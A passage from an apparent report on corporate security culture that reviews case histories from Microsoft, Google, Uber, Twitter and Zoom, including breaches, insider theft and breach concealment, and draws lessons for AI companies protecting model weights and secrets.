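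Microsoft has moved engineers to security work on a large scale. Its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 31,200 years of work, more than 20 times Lipner's estimate for the 2002 push in Windows. But such a figure can combine many people's part-time work, and it does not show how much of that work they would have done anyway. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the company's claim to the largest such effort in history because, unlike in 2002, Microsoft did not halt development of its main products. It also notes that the program coincided with a rush to add AI to everything.

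### What Microsoft's own figures establish

The fourth progress report appeared in July 2026. The table lists figures from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), along with the context needed to judge them.

| Microsoft's figure, July 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Logins that resist phishing protect 99.97% of pairs of users and devices | Whether the remaining 0.03% includes powerful accounts |
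| The company closed more than 732,000 resources to public access | How many remain open, and how many held anything sensitive |
| It removed 1.4 million unused apps | How quickly new ones accumulate |
| Default settings keep 83% of the systems that assemble software from using unapproved sources | When the other 17% will follow, and which products they build |
| More than 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory training | Whether they behave differently |
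| It added more than 100 ways to detect attacks, for a total above 350 | How often they catch a real intruder before a customer does |

Some of these are real gains in protection. Closing a resource to the public removes a way in, whatever employees believe. The completion rate for training is much weaker evidence of protection, because training achieved little in the phishing trials. Small gaps can also matter. If Microsoft had 300,000 pairs of users and devices (an invented number), the remaining 0.03% would be 90 pairs, and an attacker may need only one.

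Microsoft's summary page, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), states that three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reported that the program had 28 objectives in April 2025. If that number has not changed, about one in nine was complete after more than two and a half years, and the summary omitted ten objectives. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing figures that show the work is unfinished.

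Microsoft chooses the objectives, does the counting and decides which results to publish, so readers cannot tell from its reports whether the culture has changed. As a check, the Board had proposed that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would ask the main cloud companies each year which protections they use, and would publish their answers or refusals. An AI company could similarly have an outside firm test a random sample of the controls it reports as finished.

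### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

Later attacks test the program differently, since Microsoft does not choose when they happen. The Russian intrusion disclosed in January 2024 is weak evidence against the program, which was then only two months old.

The July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, are more relevant. The attackers targeted the version that customers run on their own servers, and the version in Microsoft's cloud was unaffected. Microsoft had released fixes for the flaws early that month, but they were incomplete, and attackers got around them. They broke into hundreds of organizations, including US government agencies, before the company could issue full repairs. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups working for the Chinese state.

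The SDL was meant to prevent incomplete repairs. Lipner and Howard wanted teams to respond to a reported flaw by looking for related ones, across a whole subsystem if necessary. Most of the figures in the July 2026 report concern Microsoft's own accounts, networks and cloud, so those figures could all improve while an older product installed at customers' sites remained weak.

Still, one serious incident cannot show that the overhaul failed, because a company with so many products will suffer some attacks even with good security habits. To judge the trend, outsiders would need several years of data on how often Microsoft's fixes are incomplete and how long old flaws go unfixed.

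### What the crisis made possible, and why the change faded

Before the worms, Microsoft had assigned two or three people to review all Windows code. A few months later, 8,500 employees were reviewing it, and Microsoft had delayed an important product. The knowledge already existed, since Howard had written his book. But customers were angry, and the chief software architect could tell every manager at once that a late release was acceptable. No single manager could have safely delayed a release while rival teams kept shipping features.

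Microsoft responded to the crisis quickly because Lipner's team already knew how to train developers. Planners needed only weeks after the memo to prepare the courses. An AI company could prepare similarly by deciding in advance which projects it would stop after a serious theft, who would review what, and which permanent rules should follow. Otherwise its leaders will improvise under pressure, and may spend the few months when most people agree on the need for change defending against whatever the last attacker did.

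A decade after the 2002 overhaul, Microsoft still used the SDL that came out of it. The Windows expert Alex Ionescu argues in Help Net Security's *From Windows 9x to 11* that it is hard to name a company that has done better under the same constraints. The Board nevertheless found that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the spirit of Gates's memo. Nobody has measured the causes, but the record suggests several.

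The process tied security reviews to product releases. Teams had to answer questions when they designed, finished and shipped code, but a signing key can stay in a running service for seven years without a release that triggers a review. The design flaw that let consumer keys open business accounts is harder to excuse, because a good threat model might have caught it.

Gates's memo also left a conflict between security and availability unresolved. He told staff to put security ahead of features, but he also listed availability as a goal and promised that outages would become "a thing of the past". The people who stopped changing keys after an outage in 2021 could have thought they were following the availability goal. An AI company will face the same conflict when a security measure interrupts a training run that costs millions of dollars, so its leaders should state in advance whether security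 or availability comes first and who may make exceptions.

Memories of the crisis must have faded too, since most employees had never seen Windows development stop for security. If 10% of the staff left each year (a hypothetical rate), only about 11% of those who received the memo in 2002 would still have been there in 2023, and because the company had grown, they would have made up an even smaller share of its staff.

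A company can guard against such drift by setting an end date whenever it suspends a protection. In 2021, Microsoft could have paused the key changes for 60 days, named an executive responsible for the automatic replacement, and required her to ask the CISO for any extension, which would have meant about a dozen requests by June 2023.

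## Google after the 2009 Aurora intrusion

When the Cyber Safety Review Board criticized Microsoft's login systems, it cited Google as a company that had rebuilt its own after an intrusion in 2009. Google now sells part of the resulting design to other businesses. The changes did much to keep outsiders out of its systems, but in January 2026 a jury convicted one of Google's own engineers, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about the computers that train its AI models.

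### What the intruders reached

Google detected the attack, later named Operation Aurora, in mid-December 2009 and disclosed it four weeks later. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the attack came from China, reached the company's internal network and resulted in the theft of unspecified intellectual property. The same attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies, including banks, media firms and chemical makers.

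Google had evidence that a main goal of the intrusion was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders apparently got into only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but no email text. The investigation also found that other people had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of activists in China, Europe and the United States, most likely after stealing their passwords or infecting their computers, which a firewall around Google's offices could not have prevented.

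A company can recover from losing some of its code, but an activist whose mail reaches the police may go to prison. Google said the attacks had turned out to be more than a security incident. It announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing its offices in China, and that it had already begun to change its infrastructure. Although Google was known for internal openness, executives in the United States made the decision without telling employees in China, the staff it affected most, probably to shield them from blame.

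### How BeyondCorp decides on a request

Most companies in 2009 protected their internal systems with a firewall and trusted any computer behind it. Employees working elsewhere connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which in effect put their laptops on the office network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that an attacker who gets past the firewall can move around inside fairly easily. Google responded by removing the privileged internal network and putting its corporate applications on the public internet. The web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the project to Aurora, while *BeyondCorp* gives the more general reason that mobile devices and cloud services had made the network boundary hard to defend.

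Suppose an engineer in a hotel wants to read a design document. A system of this kind handles her request in steps:

1. Her browser contacts a gateway that anyone on the internet can reach.
2. The gateway checks who she is through her login.
3. It checks which laptop she is using, and whether the company issued it and its software is up to date.
4. It compares both answers with the rule for that document, which might admit only her project's staff on well-maintained machines.
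5. If she passes, she can open the document, but her request for the next application goes through its own check.

An employee goes through the same steps at her desk in the office as she would elsewhere, because connecting from the office gives her no extra access. A burglar who plugs his own computer into a network socket at headquarters gets no further than he would from home. An intruder who controls her laptop while she is logged in can still do whatever she can, but only in the applications she is allowed to use, so the design protects more when she has access to fewer of them.

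### What the migration asked of employees

Google moved employees off the old network in stages, because switching it off all at once would have cut them off from tools that did not yet work without it. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* lists what this required, including local and remote service desk support, self-service instructions, tools for diagnosing why someone was denied access, and a publicity campaign.

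Google gave no overall cost in that account, but a calculation shows why it needed tools for handling refusals. If 4,000 employees each make 50 requests a day and the system wrongly refuses one in a thousand, that is 200 wrong refusals a day. If each takes 15 minutes to resolve, the company loses 50 working hours a day. An employee who cannot tell whether the problem is her account, her laptop or the rule will soon borrow a colleague's access.

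Employees also gained from the change. Saltonstall (2017), in *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive*, reports that new hires could start more easily without a VPN, replacement laptops were quick to activate, and staff could fix some access problems themselves. Saltonstall worked in Google's cloud business, which had a product to sell, so his account is likely to be favorable. Still, Google reported that most of its employees used the system every day. A control that makes remote work easier uses up less of employees' willingness to follow security rules than one that only adds steps.

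### Security keys and the decision they remove

Google also gave its employees hardware security keys, which complete a login only on the genuine website. When an employee registers a key with a site, the key creates a secret tied to that site's exact address. At each login, the browser sends the key the current site's address, and the key responds only if it has a secret for that address. The login therefore fails on a fake site, even if its address differs by only one letter and the employee doesn't notice.

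Phishing training did little in large trials, and it relies on employees to notice a wrong letter in a fake login page's address. A security key checks the address at every login, even when the employee is tired or rushed. Training can still help with attacks that involve no login page, such as a request to send a file.

*Security Keys* (2016), by the Google engineer Juan Lang and colleagues, reported that employees were more satisfied with the keys than with earlier methods and that support cost less. The team had helped develop the keys, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. Google later said that it knew of no successful phishing of staff accounts since the keys became standard. It could have missed some takeovers, but the result is what one would expect from the keys' design.

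The company also has to decide how employees will log in when they lose their keys. If 4,000 people each lose a key once in ten years, about eight a week will need another way to log in. An attacker who cannot get past the key may try to trick the service desk into issuing a replacement. A company can give each employee a spare key in advance and require a manager to confirm by video the identity of anyone who asks for another.

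This approach suits decisions for which a machine has the relevant facts. A browser can check the address of a page, and an inventory lists which laptops belong to the company. But no device can determine whether an engineer should answer a friend's question about her work, or whether a colleague has an honest reason for copying a file.

### Reviews without blame

To make such decisions, a company depends on people reporting what went wrong. In a blameless review, staff write up the conditions that allowed a failure without punishing the person who made the mistake. Google's engineers long used such reviews after outages, and the company's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) recommends them for security too.

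Suppose a researcher discovers that she left a model checkpoint in publicly accessible storage. If she expects punishment, she may delete it, tell no one, and hope that nobody copied it. In a blameless review, she would explain what she did, and the group would ask why the storage was public by default and why no alert went off. It would then assign someone to change the default by a fixed date. The company would also know to check the logs for signs that someone had copied the checkpoint.

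The book also recommends reviewing designs for security before programmers write the code, and having security specialists work closely with product teams. A specialist who sees the plan for a new storage system can suggest making data private by default in an afternoon, but changing the default later may break hundreds of programs. The book describes what experienced engineers think works and does not test it against alternatives. Google introduced these habits alongside new technology, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

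### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips run AI work in its data centers. From May 2022 to spring 2023, he copied internal documents to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of them as trade secrets.

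The stolen material covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The Justice Department did not accuse Ding of taking model weights. Someone with this material and enough money could learn how to build the machines that produce weights, and Ding told investors in China that he could build them.

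The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) also lists the protections Google had in place. The table sets them beside the prosecutors' account of what Ding did.

| Google's protection | What happened, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|
| Logs of file transfers, with automated and human checks | Ding copied material in a way that avoided immediate detection, although the logs later revealed the uploads |
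| Access to sensitive documents according to job | His job entitled him to information about the hardware, software and models |
| Comparison of badge scans with login locations | Another employee scanned his badge while he was in China |
| A contract limiting outside work | He told Google about neither of the two Chinese companies he worked with |
| Security training and a code of conduct | He had signed the code when he joined |

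BeyondCorp's identity and laptop checks could not have stopped the copying, because he was using his own account and a Google-issued laptop. His pace may also have helped him, since 1,255 documents spread evenly over the period come to about 25 a week, which could pass for normal reading. An alert for hundreds of downloads in one day would have missed that, but a running total over three months might have caught it.

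Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that Ding had asked a former intern to scan his badge. A junior employee may find it awkward to refuse a more senior colleague, especially if the request seems trivial. Security training could use this example and teach staff what to say when refusing.

### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding's activity on December 2, 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. Six days later, he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google apparently did not search for them.

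He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as the chief executive of his own startup. The news led Google to lock his laptop and search his network history. It found the uploads 587 days after the first one, although its logs had recorded them all along.

Google searched Ding's history three weeks after the interview. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so the download came after the interview. If Google had searched his history on the day he signed the statement, it could have found the older files while they were still only in his online account.

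A company with a blameless culture can still check such an explanation. An employee who reports her own mistake should not suffer for it, but security staff can look for similar transfers. When the company discovers the transfer itself, as Google did, it has more reason to examine the past year or two before closing the case. If it does this every time, the check need not imply that it thinks the employee is lying.

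The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stand. Ding received a sentence of one day less than 12 months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

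The case so far shows that one insider could take a great deal, but it doesn't show that a foreign state sent him. A background check when Ding was hired in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because he started copying three years later, around the time he was looking for work in China.

### How open Google remained inside

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company's confidentiality labels made no sense, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). One document marked "Confidential" contained a cartoon. Prosecutors had claimed in the indictment that only staff with related duties had access to the trade secrets at issue.

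The defense had good reason to stress the larger number, and the jury convicted him anyway. But the law requires only reasonable measures to keep a secret, so the jury could find him guilty of theft even if a very large number of people could read the documents. If the defense lawyers were even roughly right, much of Google's internal openness lasted more than a decade after Aurora. BeyondCorp had changed how the company verified who was requesting a document, but it did not settle how many people should be able to read it.

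This openness raises the risk of theft, which grows with the number of readers, as it does with access to model weights. If one reader in 100,000 steals the documents each year (an invented rate), the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 80% with 160,000 readers and 2% with 2,000. Ding might have been among the 2,000, because his work concerned the same data centers. But he wrote software for graphics chips, and he also took specifications for two generations of Google's own chips. Limiting access by project might have kept those specifications from him, unless his work required him to know how the two kinds of chip fitted together.

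Nobody has published an estimate of what Google gained from letting so many people read these documents, so the benefit cannot be compared with the harm. Engineers may have avoided repeating one another's work, or most of the 160,000 may never have opened any of the documents. The access logs could show how many did. An AI company could check who has used each sensitive document in the past year, let those people keep their access, and give everyone else a short summary with the name of a person to ask.

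## Uber, Twitter and Zoom: security during very fast growth

Uber, Twitter and Zoom had to decide who could see which data while their staff or customer numbers were growing very fast. This makes them more like an AI startup than Google, which had the money and engineers of an established company when it rebuilt its login systems. Uber, Twitter and Zoom all broke promises about security and ended up under orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

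Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from regulators and criminal trials, which provide dates, sums and sworn testimony that companies seldom publish. The FTC acts mainly against deceptive statements, so its complaints compare a company's promises with its practice, and most companies settle before a court examines the FTC's claims. Prosecutors focus on what they need to convict a particular person. Neither has much reason to record which employees objected or how many smaller incidents the company handled well.

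### Uber's first breach and its new security chief

In May 2014, an outsider found a key to Uber's cloud storage in code that one of its engineers had posted publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2018) alleges that Uber's engineers shared this key, which gave full control over everything in the storage. Uber did not yet limit access by job and had no written security program. Uber took four months to discover the breach.

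The FTC counted more than 100,000 drivers' names and license numbers in the file the intruder opened. Uber's 2022 *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California puts the number at about 50,000. Uber identified more affected drivers in 2016, which may explain the difference.

In November 2014, news reports described "God View", an internal tool that displayed riders' personal information. Uber replied that specialists were monitoring access to customer accounts on an ongoing basis. According to the FTC, the company was slow to follow up automated alerts between August 2015 and May 2016. For about the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of prominent insiders, such as Uber executives, unless an employee reported a colleague.

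Uber hired more security staff after the breach and in April 2015 appointed its first chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor with years of experience at large companies. The FTC was soon investigating Uber's data security, and Sullivan became one of the main people answering its questions. In August 2016 he also became deputy general counsel. On November 4 he testified under oath about the 2014 breach and the encryption of Uber's stored data.

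### The second breach and the $100,000 payment

Ten days later, Sullivan received an email from someone who claimed to have copied Uber's database. Hackers had entered Uber's private GitHub pages and found another key to the same storage. They said they got in with passwords exposed in breaches elsewhere. They took unencrypted files with about 25.6 million names and email addresses and 607,000 driver's license numbers from the United States alone. Worldwide, the theft affected about 57 million people.

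The security team cut off the hackers within hours. It reset passwords, introduced two-factor authentication for GitHub accounts and replaced the storage keys. The repair was fast and competent compared with the response to most breaches.

Sullivan also told his team to tightly control knowledge of the breach. The hackers wanted a six-figure sum, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards outside researchers who report flaws responsibly. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a nondisclosure agreement that falsely stated they had not taken any. They first signed under pseudonyms, then signed again under their real names after Uber tracked them down.

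Uber told neither the FTC nor the people affected. According to Judge McKeown (2025) in *USA v. Sullivan*, Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, knew of the agreement, but Sullivan didn't tell the general counsel and told other employees that the general counsel knew. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that the stored data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017 and asked what had happened, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November.

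### Why concealment was attractive

Sullivan had strong personal reasons to stay silent. A second breach of the same kind, in the same storage, would have discredited testimony he had given ten days earlier. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he told a subordinate they "can't let this get out", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. Uber was also near the end of an FTC investigation, and silence helped it reach a preliminary settlement in August 2017, which the FTC withdrew when it learned of the breach.

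Uber's reporting lines let him act on these reasons. He ran the security team, held a senior legal title and helped answer the FTC, so he was responsible for reporting a failure that embarrassed him more than anyone else. A lawyer assigned to his team helped him draft the nondisclosure agreement. Employees who wondered whether the company had a duty to report could see that a lawyer was involved and that the chief executive knew. Calling the payment a bug bounty also made it look respectable.

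The company's interests were different from his. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the attorneys general of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. Suppose that prompt disclosure would have cost $20 million (an invented figure). Silence was then the cheaper choice only if the chance *q* of discovery satisfied

148*q* < 20,

or *q* below about 14%. If a secret has a 10% chance of coming out each year, the chance passes that limit in the second year, at 19%, and reaches 65% within ten years. An executive who expects to leave after two years may never face most of that risk, whereas disclosure would hurt him at once. The calculation exaggerates the cost of hiding the breach, because Uber would probably have paid some of the $148 million for the breach itself.

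Concealment would be even easier at an AI company with need-to-know rules, because an instruction to keep a subject tightly controlled would sound normal there. The company should state that these rules never prevent anyone from reporting an incident to the general counsel. Reporting to the chief executive would not have been enough at Uber, because he already knew. Someone outside the security department should decide whether the company must notify regulators or customers, and whether to pay anyone who has taken its data.

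### Sullivan's conviction and the appeal

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. The jurors rejected his argument that other executives knew of the breach and were responsible for not reporting it, according to Insurance Journal's *Ex-Uber Security Chief Gets No Prison Time for Hack Coverup* (2023). Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years of probation and a $50,000 fine.

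Many security executives thought the company had made Sullivan a scapegoat, and some feared prosecution for doing their jobs. The judge received 186 letters, at least one signed by more than 50 CISOs, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. He doubted that the writers understood the facts, since the case was about deliberately deceiving an investigator. But he agreed with them in part, calling Kalanick "at least as culpable" and asking why prosecutors had not charged him. Sullivan told the court that he should have fought for transparency, and that he advised other security chiefs to demand it and to quit if their companies ignored them.

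On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement with the hackers had authorized their access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this argument in March 2025. McKeown wrote that authorization depends on the moment of access, because extortionists would otherwise demand it as part of the ransom, and honest researchers might become criminals if companies later withdrew permission for work they had already done. The court denied a rehearing that November, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

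Uber itself avoided prosecution through an agreement with the US Attorney's Office, which gave it credit for disclosing the breach under new leaders, rebuilding its legal and security departments and cooperating against Sullivan. The agreement's statement of facts, which Uber accepted as true, is a valuable source, but Uber had good reason to accept an account that blamed people who had left. The prosecutors' press release on the sentence wrongly dates Uber's preliminary settlement to summer 2016, before the second breach had happened.

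### The 2022 intrusion

Uber had another breach in September 2022, while Sullivan was on trial. Uber said the intruder used the password of an outside contractor, who rejected several login requests before accepting one. The intruder reached several internal tools and copied some chat messages and invoice data. Uber said it had found no sign that the intruder had accessed the databases that hold users' sensitive information.

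Uber disclosed this intrusion the same day. This is weak evidence that it had improved since 2016, because the intruder had announced himself to employees in the company chat and Uber could hardly have kept the intrusion quiet. He also claimed to have found an administrator's password in a script. If that is true, Uber had made much the same mistake for the third time in eight years, although its managers, security team and legal obligations had all changed.

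### Twitter's 2011 order and the Saudi recruits

Twitter had its first serious security failures when it was still very small. Intruders twice gained administrative control of the service in 2009, once by guessing a weak password, and sent messages from other people's accounts. The FTC found that almost every employee had had administrative control. Its order, which became final in 2011, required Twitter to run a comprehensive security program, with an outside assessment every two years for ten years, and barred the company from misleading users about security for twenty years.

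Saudi Arabia nevertheless obtained private data through Twitter's staff a few years later. Ahmad Abouammo worked at Twitter from 2013 to 2015 as a media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. His job gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' private identifying data, according to a preview of Abouammo's Supreme Court case (Collins, 2026). Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official information on Saudi dissidents for $300,000, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney.

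A jury convicted him in 2022, and he was sentenced to more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but ordered the sentence reconsidered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his separate conviction for falsifying an invoice to mislead the FBI. Prosecutors had brought that charge in California, but he had made the invoice at home in Seattle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling settled where prosecutors may bring such a charge and did not address whether he had passed on the data.

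Prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up thousands of accounts in 2015 for Saudi officials. He left for Saudi Arabia soon after Twitter confronted him and has not stood trial, so the charges are unproven.

Abouammo was not an engineer or a security specialist. His work put him in touch with prominent people in the region, so a foreign government could easily approach him, and his access to the tool gave it a reason to. An AI company should therefore check the access of staff who deal with governments and large customers as carefully as it checks its researchers' access. For example, a partnerships manager could request a particular customer's record from a colleague, who would ask what it was for.

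### The 2020 account takeovers

On July 15, 2020, a small group led by a 17-year-old from Florida took over prominent Twitter accounts, including those of Joe Biden and Barack Obama, and used them to advertise a cryptocurrency fraud. The hackers had phoned employees, posing as Twitter's IT department, and persuaded some to enter their passwords on a fake page. They targeted 130 accounts and collected about $118,000. With the same tools, a state might have read politicians' private messages or posted a false warning of war.

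New York's Department of Financial Services investigated because the fraud affected cryptocurrency companies that it regulates. It found that Twitter had not had a CISO since December 2019, seven months before the attack, and treated the vacancy as a sign of weak leadership on security. The whole company had started working from home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and employees were having trouble with remote connections, which made the callers' story believable. A CISO would have been the obvious person to ask how staff could tell a genuine support call from a false one, though nobody can show that a CISO would have stopped the calls.

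Twitter appointed a new CISO that September and later gave employees hardware security keys. In November it also hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security researcher, as its head of security.

### Zatko's disclosure and the 2022 penalty

Twitter dismissed Zatko in January 2022. That July he sent US authorities a disclosure, which the press published in August. He said that about half of Twitter's employees had access to production, the live systems that run the service and hold users' data, and that the company kept too few logs to know what they did there. He also said that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order.

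Twitter called Zatko's account a "false narrative" and said it had dismissed him for poor performance and ineffective leadership. It told CNN that engineering and product staff could enter production only with a specific business justification, and that departments such as finance, sales and legal could not enter it at all. The two descriptions of access may be compatible. If engineering and product staff made up around half of the company, the dispute was about whether requiring a justification kept anyone out. An outsider would need the logs to settle that, and Zatko said they did not exist.

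Zatko had a grievance against Twitter, but he also had direct knowledge, and he repeated his main claims under oath to the Senate. Those claims resemble what the FTC had found more than a decade earlier. This makes it plausible that broad access continued after the order, though it does not confirm his numbers.

Twitter paid the FTC $150 million in May 2022 for breaking that order by letting advertisers target ads using phone numbers and email addresses that it had asked users for to protect their accounts. More than 140 million users had supplied such details over six years. The penalty was about 11 days of Twitter's 2021 revenue. It was for breaking a promise about how these details would be used and didn't cover the account takeovers or the Saudi recruitment, so the size of such penalties is a poor guide to how much harm a security failure did. The new order did require Twitter to limit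 employees' access to personal data.

Twitter's new CISO and its heads of privacy and compliance resigned in November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company.

### Zoom's ninety days

Zoom made video meeting software mainly for businesses with their own IT departments. When the pandemic began, schools and families started using it too, and daily participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020. Strangers broke into classes and shouted abuse. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from listening in, but journalists and researchers found that its meetings lacked it.

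On April 1, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologized and stopped all work on new features for 90 days. He moved its engineers to security, privacy and safety, much as Microsoft had halted Windows development in 2002. Zoom hired Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, as an outside adviser, and formed a council of CISOs from other companies. Yuan answered questions in a weekly public webinar. In June, Zoom appointed a new CISO.

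A feature freeze works because it applies to everyone, so engineers who repair old flaws don't fall behind colleagues who ship new features. It also frees people from different teams at the same time, which helps when a repair affects the whole product. If an AI company with 400 engineers froze features for 13 weeks, it would have 5,200 engineer-weeks for repairs. The same engineers would need two and a half years to do as much work if they each gave a tenth of their time. But they could continue afterwards, whereas a freeze ends with a backlog of postponed features and managers impatient to ship them.

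The freeze also hurt Zoom less than it would have hurt most companies. Customers were arriving faster than Zoom could serve them, and its revenue in the quarter to April 2020 was 169% higher than a year earlier. A company losing customers to a rival would find it much harder to go three months without new features. An AI company could reduce the harm by pausing product launches but letting training runs continue, as long as the repairs did not require changes to the training systems.

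### Repairs and publicity at Zoom

Some of Zoom's measures protected users immediately. The company turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many accounts, so a teacher who had never opened the settings could keep strangers out. It also strengthened its ordinary encryption by the end of May. Outsiders could check both changes by using the product.

Other measures mainly rebuilt trust. The adviser and the council brought expertise, but Zoom chose them and could ignore them. In July, Yuan reported that the company had released more than 100 features for safety, security and privacy, but that count doesn't measure how much safer the product became. The weekly webinars were also publicity, but they were useful because customers can notice missed deadlines when a company announces its plans. For instance, Zoom had promised a report on government requests for data and did not publish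 it within the 90 days.

Zoom took longer than the freeze to deliver end-to-end encryption. It bought Keybase, an encryption company, in May 2020 and began to offer the feature in October. Zoom had first planned to reserve the feature for paying customers, but dropped that limit after protests.

In November 2020, Zoom settled with the FTC, which alleged that the company had made false claims about its encryption since at least 2016. The complaint also covered software that Zoom had secretly installed on Mac computers to bypass a safeguard in Apple's browser. Zoom said it had already fixed the problems. The settlement required a security program and outside assessments every two years, but no payment. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement gave customers nothing. The freeze had repaired parts of the product, and the order added an obligation that would continue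 after the public lost interest.

Zoom's 90-day freeze did less to address the risk from insiders. In December 2020, US prosecutors charged a Zoom employee in China with helping Chinese authorities shut down meetings held that May and June, during the freeze, to commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom dismissed him, and no court has tried the charges.

### Growth and leaders' choices

The table compares the companies around the time of their best-known failures. The growth figures use different measures because no single one is available for all three.

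| | Uber | Twitter | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Value of bookings more than doubled in 2016, to $20 billion | Staff grew by about half from the end of 2019 to the end of 2021 | Daily participants rose twentyfold in three months |
| Access breadth | One shared key to all stored data until 2014; keys still in code in 2016 | Almost all staff had administrative control until 2009; about half had production access in 2022, according to Zatko | Zoom held the keys to meetings it called end-to-end encrypted |
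| Security leadership | First chief in 2015, also deputy general counsel from 2016 | No CISO from December 2019 to September 2020 | Outside adviser in April 2020, new CISO in June |
| Trigger | Email from hackers in 2016 | Account takeovers in 2020 | Public criticism in March 2020 |
| Response | Fast repair, payment and a year of silence | New CISO, new head of security and hardware keys | 90-day freeze with public progress reports |
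| Relapse | Intrusion through a contractor in 2022 | Loss of three senior officers in November 2022 | None as serious on record, but an alleged insider acted during the freeze |

Growth explains many of the first failures. A shared key is convenient for a few engineers but can become dangerous once hundreds use it, without anyone deciding to take that risk. Zoom's old defaults suited offices with IT staff, and its leaders could not have foreseen that half the world's schools would close within weeks. New companies also collect data faster than they organize it.

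Fast growth is a weaker excuse for a security problem once a company knows about it. Uber learned in 2014 that keys in its code could open its storage, and two years later its code still contained such keys. Nearly all of the personal data stolen in 2016 dated from before July 2015 and was in old backup files, so Uber could have encrypted or deleted it without slowing any new product. Uber also didn't require two-factor authentication for GitHub accounts until the hackers wrote to the company. Since the security team could introduce that requirement during an emergency, it could probably have done so earlier, under normal conditions.

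Twitter's staff grew by about 24% a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. That is fast, but far slower than the doubling many startups go through, and the company had already been under the FTC's order for about nine years. Its leaders had time to reduce access and, because of the order, a legal reason to do it.

Some of the worst decisions had nothing to do with growth. Sullivan lied to Uber's new chief executive, who had asked him directly. Zoom described its encryption falsely for years before the pandemic brought it many more users. Twitter went without a CISO for about nine months, although a company can name an acting CISO in a day while it looks for a permanent one.

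## Hiring security staff from intelligence and defense agencies

Few people have ever caught a spy, and most of them learned how in government, so AI companies have begun to recruit from the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Counterintelligence hiring is new at the leading AI companies, according to Revelio Labs, a research firm cited in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Most of the jobs pay from $200,000 to about $500,000.

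### Which security jobs come first

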